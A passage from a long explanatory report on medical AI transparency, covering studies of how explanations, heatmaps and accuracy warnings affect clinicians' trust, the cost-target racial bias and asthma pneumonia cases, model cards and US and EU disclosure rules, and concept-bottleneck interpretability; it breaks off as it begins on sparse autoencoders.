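| Answers with explanations that expose errors | 60 | 5 | 65 | 60 + 25 = 85 |

Persuasive explanations make the doctor follow far more of the program's advice, and she would probably report more trust in the program if surveyed. But she also makes five more mistakes than she did without them. Explanations that expose errors halve her mistakes and barely change how often she follows the advice.

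If the program in this example were always right, both kinds of explanation would look equally good. An experiment therefore has to include cases where the advice is wrong and count those cases separately.

### What physicians asked for

Physicians wanted computer advisers to explain their advice well before anyone had tested whether explanations helped. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians, of whom 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing and 61 were faculty or local doctors affiliated with the medical school. The physicians rated 15 possible features of a computer adviser from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, and never making an error in planning treatment scored −0.25.

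These preferences are reasonable, because human consultants also make mistakes and their colleagues can question them. But the survey measured what physicians wanted, not whether explanations would help them catch errors. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", but a persuasive justification can make physicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

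### The apartment with three bathrooms

The closest test of showing people a model's general assumptions used property prices instead of patients. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, but chose ordinary apartments for which every version predicted the same price.

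In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula understood its assumptions and were the best at working out what price the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who had the eight-feature version with its formula hidden, but they did not follow the model's predictions any more closely. Yet on ordinary apartments, the average participant would have done better by accepting the model's price.

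The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added the full amount for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

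The other two experiments suggest why. When 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before using the model, those who saw the formula no longer did worse. In the last experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the visible formula again did worse without the warning, but the groups did not differ significantly when the warning was shown. The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, the chain broke at the third link, because people understood the assumption but did not notice that it failed in this case.

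A teacher running a class from a form full of coloured cells might be distracted in the same way. A gastroenterologist reviewing the form at her desk is in a different position, since she knows the subject and has no patient to decide about. The best evidence that a visible model can help such a reader is that the researchers came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and seeing where it would go wrong, even though the same formula hindered people who were busy estimating a price.

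Developers could also tell users directly what kinds of mistakes to expect. In 2021 experiments on AI diagnosis, *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* tested a detailed general explanation of this sort. The explanation had little immediate effect on participants' satisfaction, but a larger effect on how much they felt they knew after working through the scenario. These are self-ratings, so they do not show that anyone caught more errors, but they suggest that a general warning means more to users once they have seen some cases.

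### Heatmaps and a biased model

In 2023, a University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour published a test of explanations for single diagnoses. In the test, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All of them saw an AI model's ratings for some patients, and about half also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73 per cent, and The Hospitalist gives the results as changes from that figure.

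| Model | Without heatmap (231 clinicians) | With heatmap (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these patients. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice that the model was using these features and to stop relying on it. They mostly did not, and the gap of about two points between the groups could easily be due to chance.

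To use the heatmap, a clinician had to infer from a patch of colour over some bones that the model was responding to age. A sentence stating that the model rates pneumonia as likely in anyone over 80 would have removed that step. The team did not test such a sentence, so the result is stronger evidence against heatmaps than against disclosing assumptions. The result also comes from an online survey of generalists, and radiologists might have read the heatmaps better.

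Specialists may not gain much from highlighted images either. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent when the software also highlighted the parts of the image it had based the prediction on. The 0.8-point gain from highlighting was not statistically significant.

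### Explanations in words

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which doctors may find easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups that diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked without help. The other three got advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

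| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

(The ranges cover wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations.)

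The clearest case of explanation helping is the study by Spitzer and colleagues, who attribute the benefit of GPT-4's step-by-step advice to radiologists spotting errors more easily when they could follow the reasoning. Radiologists given this advice followed it when it was wrong less often than those given a list, but about as often as those given a single diagnosis. Some of the benefit may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though they point out that this also removes cases where the advice made the most difference.

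The radiologists may not have been checking the explanations closely. In the step-by-step group, they accepted a correct diagnosis 90.8 per cent of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0 per cent of the time when it was incorrect. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the explanation. All these figures come from few cases (GPT-4 gave the step-by-step group only four wrong diagnoses), so one unusual patient could have shifted them.

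The list led radiologists to accept most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, but radiologists in all three groups found the advice about equally helpful. A hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors would therefore have had no reason to avoid the list.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The same could happen with the six disease tracks on the Maryland form.

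### Too much trust and too little

General knowledge of AI does not reliably protect doctors from its bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, which about 70 per cent did. The researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

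Written cases leave out the conversation in which a doctor gathers the facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) reported on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family physicians and patients simulated by a language model. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one 74.6 per cent of the time with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it.

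The assistant also ran in the background when physicians could not see it, so the researchers could check how often physicians made the same mistakes without seeing its suggestions. When its main suggestions were wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched one of them in 38.8 per cent of consultations if the suggestions were hidden and 55.8 per cent if they were visible. Without the hidden comparison, all of the 55.8 per cent might have looked like blind trust. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it is large enough to worry about. The study did not test the assistant without reasons, so it is unclear whether the reasons increased or reduced over-trust. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

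Doctors can also trust a program too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, the 50 participants had median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to it missed most of the improvement it could offer.

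Doctors may behave differently in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients published in January 2026, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which is some evidence that working doctors do not simply copy a chatbot's output. But the comparison does not show whether the doctors weighed the output carefully or ignored it, or what they would have done with a planted error.

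### Warnings and track records

The most promising recent result on catching errors came from showing physicians how accurate the system was likely to be, without explaining how it reasons. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors inserted deliberately. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

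Like the warning about the three-bathroom apartment, the traffic light directs attention to the case where something may be wrong. Both results favour telling people when to be suspicious over showing them everything and relying on them to notice problems. However, the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could be responsible for the gain, and it did not compare them with an explanation. A light controlled by other language models will also stay green for any mistake they share with ChatGPT.

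The Maryland team could apply the same idea to an authored model. When a simulated patient still has heartburn on a drug, the screen could display a note that the simulator does not model non-acid reflux. The teacher would see a general assumption when it mattered, without needing to remember it from a long form. Unlike the traffic light, the note would not depend on another program's assessment, but the team could write notes only for omissions it already knew about.

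Telling users how well a system performs overall can be as useful as explaining its individual predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely. The 121 participants received AI advice with one of three additions: the system's overall performance, the features behind each prediction, or similar examples. All three groups detected between 60 and 62 per cent of true infections, compared with 10 per cent when they used a conventional scoring rule.

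A track record, especially a short one, can also mislead. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Even for very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

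Ten correct results in a row are weaker evidence of a program's reliability than they seem. A program that is wrong one time in ten will still get its first ten cases right about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The results also have to come from patients similar to those the program will be used on. A reflux model that had matched hundreds of people with acid reflux would have given users no reason to trust it for non-acid reflux.

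### Trust in institutions

Doctors rely on many things they have not checked themselves, including laboratory results and colleagues' opinions. Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, report the views of 18 experts from medicine, computer science, philosophy and other fields. They call trust in a system "warranted" when the system's actual trustworthiness has caused it. They cite evidence that physicians may accept a system they cannot explain if it has been properly validated and they can get other detailed information about it. The group expects communication and good experiences with AI to matter most to users ultimately, but the mammogram experiment shows that good experiences can easily produce unwarranted trust.

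*Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 82 papers on trust in healthcare AI. In 30 of them, trust depends on properties of the system and its setting, such as explainability. In another 15, trust lies in relationships between people and institutions. Piehl and colleagues criticise the common view that mistrust is a gap in knowledge that explanation can fill. A doctor might understand a model perfectly and still hesitate to use it because she does not know who would be liable for a mistake.

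They also object that papers on "appropriate" trust rarely discuss who decides what is appropriate. This matters little in an experiment, because the researchers know the right diagnoses and can count how often doctors followed wrong advice. Deciding how much trust is appropriate is harder when experts disagree about the subject being modeled. If gastroenterologists disagree about whether reflux damage heals without medication, they will also disagree about how far a teacher should trust a simulator in which it does not.

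A clinician could reasonably use a model whose form she has never read if a hospital or regulator has examined its assumptions, tested it on suitable patients and would withdraw it if it failed. Transparency still matters, but most of all to the people doing that work, who need to see inside the model just as the researchers needed the formula to find the apartment that would make it fail. They also have to keep checking, because a system that deserved trust when it was new can stop deserving it, as the amiodarone alert in Boston did.

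## What can be disclosed about a model learned from data

The people who check a model for a hospital depend on what its developers can tell them. The Maryland team could in principle list every assumption in its reflux model, because someone on the team wrote each one. The developers of a model learned from data did not write most of its content and may not know what that content is.

Maass and Storey (2021), in *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning*, contrast machine learning with traditional software, in which programmers implement a design. Machine learning developers start with a general formula containing numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts until the formula fits the data as closely as possible.

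Suppose a team had records of thousands of untreated reflux patients and wanted to predict how long inflammation lasts. It might start with this formula:

predicted days = w₀ + w₁ × hours of acid exposure + w₂ × age

The computer looks for the three weights that give the smallest total error. One common measure of the error for each patient is:

½ × (predicted days − actual days)²

If the formula gives 160 days for some patient, the team can provide more information about that figure than the Maryland form does, because it can point to the patients and to how well the weights fit them. But nobody chose the weights because of a belief about the disease, so the team can't give a medical reason for them. If w₂ were negative, so that inflammation seemed to last less time in older people, the team would have to investigate why, like anyone else. With only three weights, the team would at least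 notice the negative one. A large neural network can have billions of weights, and it is hard to find anything among them that a doctor would recognise.

The team did choose what to predict (the target), which was the length of inflammation rather than, say, pain. It also chose which patients to learn from, which facts about them to use as inputs, and how to handle patients whose acid exposure nobody had measured. Finally, it chose to measure error by squaring each mistake. Squaring makes one mistake of 20 days count as much as 100 mistakes of two days, so the fitted formula will make many small errors if that avoids a few large ones. Developers can disclose all of these choices, however complicated the model is.

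### A program that predicted cost instead of illness

A poor choice of target can do serious harm even when the model predicts that target well. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45 per cent individually.

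The program was trained to predict the total cost of a patient's care in the following year. Its inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included diagnoses, drugs and past costs, but not race. Hospitals treated the score as a measure of medical need. Sicker people generally do need more care, but patients generate costs only when they receive it. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination, and distrust of the health system.

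The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A developer who checked the program for racial bias by comparing predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness instead. At the threshold for automatic help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

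That simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no program can know in advance. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data and changed only the target.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
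| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models selected patients who were much sicker and more expensive than average, so a developer could have defended any of them. But the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the last model as with the first.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84 per cent.

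Disclosing the target might not have been enough to prevent the problem. Cost was the industry's usual target, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used programs, it judged them by how accurately they predicted it. The actuaries knew what the scores meant, but they also needed to ask whether cost reflects need equally well for everyone. The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who got the extra help, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

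### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the cost example, the researchers could trace the harm to someone's choice, but harm can also come from a link in the data that nobody chose. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but the project team decided not to use them because of a rule produced by a simpler program, whose if-then rules people could read. According to that rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die.

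The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But if a hospital had used the pattern to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive.

The team knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without asthma as an input, but was more worried about similar patterns it had not found. For example, pregnant women might also get unusually prompt care and so appear to be at low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method that was less accurate but readable.

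Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a type of model that is both readable and accurate. It is an additive model, which means that it calculates a separate contribution to the risk from each fact about the patient and adds them up:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a graph showing how one fact, such as age, changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. The function g converts the probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the terms can add up to any number but a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

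A baseline risk of 10 per cent is −2.2 in log odds. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the fever adds exactly 1 and nothing else about the patient matters, the total is −0.85, a 30 per cent risk of death. If the patient also has asthma and the asthma graph subtracts 0.3, the predicted risk falls to 24 per cent.

A physician can see from the asthma graph that the effect points the wrong way and delete the graph, which returns the prediction to 30 per cent. This is easy because the model has only 56 graphs, one for each of 46 facts and ten pairs of facts. The researchers also made each graph average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. In a neural network, the effect of asthma is usually spread across many weights that also process other facts, so there is no single part to delete.

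The physician could instead redraw the graph so that asthma adds to the risk. If it added 0.3, the prediction would be 37 per cent. Someone would have to choose the 0.3, because the data contain little about what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care. Users of the repaired model would need to know who chose that value and why, as they do for the 160 days.

Deleting the asthma graph is also different from retraining the model without asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining without a fact changes the graphs for related facts. The graph for wheezing might then absorb some of the asthma effect, where a physician would be less likely to spot it.

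The researchers found further problems in the other graphs. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients get care earlier. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later summary of the work, the researchers write that they believe the 1990s neural network had learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-based program had not produced a rule about it.

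The graphs also showed how missing data had been handled. In 91 per cent of the records the heart rate was 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No recorded rate was between 40 and 120, the range that includes almost every healthy adult. The model predicted a lower risk for patients who had not had a test for blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. Its predictions could therefore be wrong at a hospital that tests everyone, even if the patients there are just like those in the data.

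Making the model readable sacrificed little or no accuracy here. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The additive model scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two more complex methods. The comparison did not include a new neural network. These results are good evidence that a model can be both readable and accurate when the records consist of ages and test results. They are weaker evidence for chest X-rays, because a graph for a single pixel would mean nothing to a doctor.

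Size is another limit. The researchers' second additive model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 graphs, and few people would read them all. The researchers suggest showing the graphs that matter most for each patient, but a reader who saw only those could miss a dangerous one that affects few people.

Testing the pneumonia model on more patients would not have exposed the asthma problem. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so the unrepaired model was right about them, and repairing it would probably lower its test score. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls such a model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer needs to predict outcomes under the usual care, but a doctor's decision can change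 that care.

### What a model card leaves out

A model card is a short document that describes a learned model to people who did not build it. It typically covers the model's purpose, the patients it is meant for, its training data, its test results and its known risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compares this kind of information to a nutrition label. Cards for the two models above might describe the developers' choices like this:

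| Choice | Extra-help program | Pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Total cost of care in the following year | Death from pneumonia |
| Population | A national set of patients | 9,847 adults with pneumonia |
| Inputs | A year of insurance claims, without race | 46 facts from the patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and X-ray |
| Missing data | Illness that nobody treated leaves no claim | Unmeasured or presumed normal values count as 0 |
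| Measure of accuracy | Predicted against actual cost | AUC |

A careful reader could learn a lot from this table. On seeing "total cost", they should ask which patients get less care than they need, and they should worry about the 0 for missing values if their hospital records them differently. But the table does not mention that asthma lowers the predicted risk, because the developers did not choose that. They could add it to the card's list of known risks once they had found it. In the 1990s, such a list for the neural network could have included asthma but not chest pain.

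Test results show some of a model's behaviour, but mostly its average behaviour. Oneto and Chicco (2025), in *Nine quick tips for trustworthy machine learning in the biomedical sciences*, point out that guarantees for every individual patient are still not possible. For example, if one patient in 20 has a certain condition, a model could be right for 90 per cent of patients overall, but for only 52 per cent of those with the condition and 92 per cent of those without it.

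Reporting accuracy separately for each group would catch the problem in this example, but it would not have caught either of the real problems. The extra-help program predicted costs well for Black patients, and the low death rate among asthmatic patients was real, so both models' cards would have been reassuring. The errors appeared only when someone asked whether the target was right, or what would happen if hospitals acted on the predictions.

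Developers can also supply an explanation of each prediction, produced by separate software after the model has run. Oneto and Chicco warn that such explanations only approximate what happens inside an opaque model, and recommend treating them as hypotheses to test. The additive model does not have this problem, because its predictions come directly from the graphs the physician reads.

### What the law requires

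Since January 2025, US rules have required something close to a model card for predictive tools in certified health-record software. HHS (2023), the US health department, called the requirement the first of its kind and said certified software supported care at more than 96 per cent of hospitals. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the legal definition, which covers tools whose models "derive relationships from training data". It would not cover rules that people wrote, like MYCIN's. For those, the regulations required a shorter list of information, which HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) sets out. The list included the developer, the source of funding and a bibliographic citation, the kind of evidence missing from the Maryland form.

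Developers of predictive tools had to provide 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them: who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, its performance, and how the developer will maintain it. Developers had to give this information in plain language but could put it behind a link. They also had to manage the tool's risks.

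In December 2025, ONC, the federal office that certifies the software, proposed to "fully remove" what it called the model card requirements, according to its page *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements.

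ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, abolishes both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks, although ONC dropped more than half of the removals it had proposed for other parts of the programme. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, part of ONC's reasoning was that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users.

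That report is plausible, since a doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to read 31 entries about a risk score. But it is a weak argument for repeal, because the most likely readers are the people who choose and check software for a whole hospital, and the association that represents hospitals wanted to keep the information. A stronger argument would be that a truthful card could have looked reassuring in both cases above, although that is also a reason to improve the cards.

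Developers may still publish the information voluntarily, and hospitals can demand it. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that much of what the rule removes will now depend on contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on a disclosure clause more easily than a rural clinic.

Some developers also have a legal reason to explain their software. US law exempts certain programs that advise clinicians from regulation as medical devices, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration issued new guidance on these exemptions in 2026. The requirement for independent review is easier to apply to authored rules, which a doctor can read and check against the patient, than to a neural network. A description of the network's training data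 and test results gives a doctor grounds for trusting it in general, but does not show why it made a recommendation for a particular patient. Programs that analyse medical images cannot use the exemption.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers will have to give users instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. They will also have to keep technical documentation for the authorities on their main design choices and assumptions, including what the system is designed to optimise. That entry would have shown a regulator that the extra-help program predicted cost. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

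## Looking for concepts inside learned models

A regulator can find out from a developer's documentation what a model was designed to optimise, but not what it learned from the data. Graphs can show what an additive model learned, but a large neural network turns its input into long lists of unlabelled numbers, layer after layer. If researchers could recover readable concepts from those layers, outside physicians could inspect a learned model much as they can inspect the Maryland form.

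Researchers have tried to do this in several ways. The table compares three of them.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who names the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Cases for which experts have recorded both the answer and the concepts | A score for each concept, and an answer calculated from the scores | Experts, before training |
| Sparse autoencoder | The internal activity of a finished model | A long list of features, few of them active at once | People or another model, after training |
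| Written reasoning | A question | Text that leads to an answer | The model, as it writes |

### Grading a knee in two steps

A concept bottleneck model first uses an input x, such as an X-ray, to calculate scores c for a list of named concepts. It then calculates its answer y from those scores alone:

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used 36,369 knee X-rays to train and test models that grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. Their ten concepts described bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone in different parts of the knee. Radiologists already use such signs to decide the grade, so this task suits the method unusually well.

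One way to train such a model is to minimise two kinds of error together:

total error = error in the grade + λ × error in the concept scores

The developers choose λ, which determines how closely the scores must match the radiologists' own. On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck model was at least as accurate as an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 of a grade compared with 0.44. On photographs of birds, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

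The main attraction for a clinician is that she can correct a concept. Suppose f is a simple weighted sum:

grade = 0.2 + 0.5 × bone spurs + 0.7 × narrowing

The model scores an X-ray 2 for bone spurs and 1 for narrowing, so the grade is 1.9. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the 2 to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.9. She can do this without knowing how the network reads pixels. In most of Koh and colleagues' knee models, f was a small neural network, so the effect of removing the spur could also depend on the other scores. Corrections helped less when the researchers used a weighted sum for f, and they could not explain why.

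The researchers simulated radiologists' corrections by replacing the model's scores with ones that radiologists had recorded earlier. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But a model trained with a very small λ became slightly worse when corrected, because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

Corrections may achieve less on other tasks. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) tested the method on medical images, and in one comparison corrections raised accuracy only from 57 to 59 per cent.

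The list of concepts is itself an assumption. Koh and colleagues dropped eight rare signs, including cysts, because the data contained too few examples, so a radiologist who notices a cyst has no score to correct. Some people had never been assessed for most of the signs, and the researchers recorded those signs as absent. As with the heart rates of 0 in the pneumonia data, users would need to know this.

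### When a score contains more than its name

Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem known as leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it with handwritten digits. They trained one network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network to decide from those two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so neither concept was ever present. The second network should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

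The second network could do this because it received exact scores instead of a yes or no. A 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 2 does, so even very low scores contain clues about the digit's shape.

A doctor could easily draw a false conclusion from such a score. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model whose "increased tremor" score predicts Parkinson's disease well. The score may contain other information about the patient, so its success does not show that tremor and the disease go together in the data. Leakage can also spoil a correction. If the "bone spurs" score for a knee also reflected the patient's age, a radiologist who set the score to 0 would erase the information about age too, and the grade would change for a reason she could not see.

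*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage will often make a model less accurate, because it confines the model to a list of concepts that is rarely complete. On this view, leakage is acceptable if the model stays accurate and corrections still improve its answers.

Corrections often fail that test when a user makes only some of them. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird-recognition models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. The researchers had trained some of the models to do well once every concept was correct. Even so, in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the average error at some point rose above its level before any correction. An additional training penalty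 reduced this to 51.4 per cent. Most of the increases were probably small, since the count includes increases of any size. But partial corrections are the ones that matter in practice, because busy radiologists are likely to correct only two concepts out of ten.

A model can also avoid harmful corrections by hardly responding to any. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore separate two effects:

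error after correction = error before correction + harm − useful gain

A model that ignored every correction would show no harm from corrections, but also no gain. Lai and colleagues compared two training methods on breast ultrasound images from three sources, using six features that specialists had recorded, such as the lesion's margin and orientation. In all 21 comparisons, training for the worst case reduced the harm but reduced the useful gain by more, so a hospital that chose the model with less harm would have chosen the less helpful one. Both models started from the same predictions, so these comparisons test how the models respond to corrections rather than the complete models.

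Leakage scores need similar care. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much extra information about the answer leaked into the concepts in four designs. The standard bottleneck scored 0.0523 and another design scored only 0.0017. The second design calculates its answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts do not explain the answer despite the low leakage score.

Some concepts are also too close to the answer to explain it. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried to identify patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. They warn that a concept such as low blood oxygen may be part of how doctors define the syndrome. To address this, they had a language model extract further concepts from clinical notes, such as pneumonia, and performance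 improved by 8 to 10 per cent. But one of the new concepts was the overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, and the clinician who decided which patients had it had also read the notes. Telling a user that the model diagnosed ARDS because the notes suggested it would explain little.

### Naming the features of a finished model

Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of concepts in advance. Suppose a finished model represents each X-ray as 1,000 numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the network represents more than 1,000 concepts by spreading each one over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of features:

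h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

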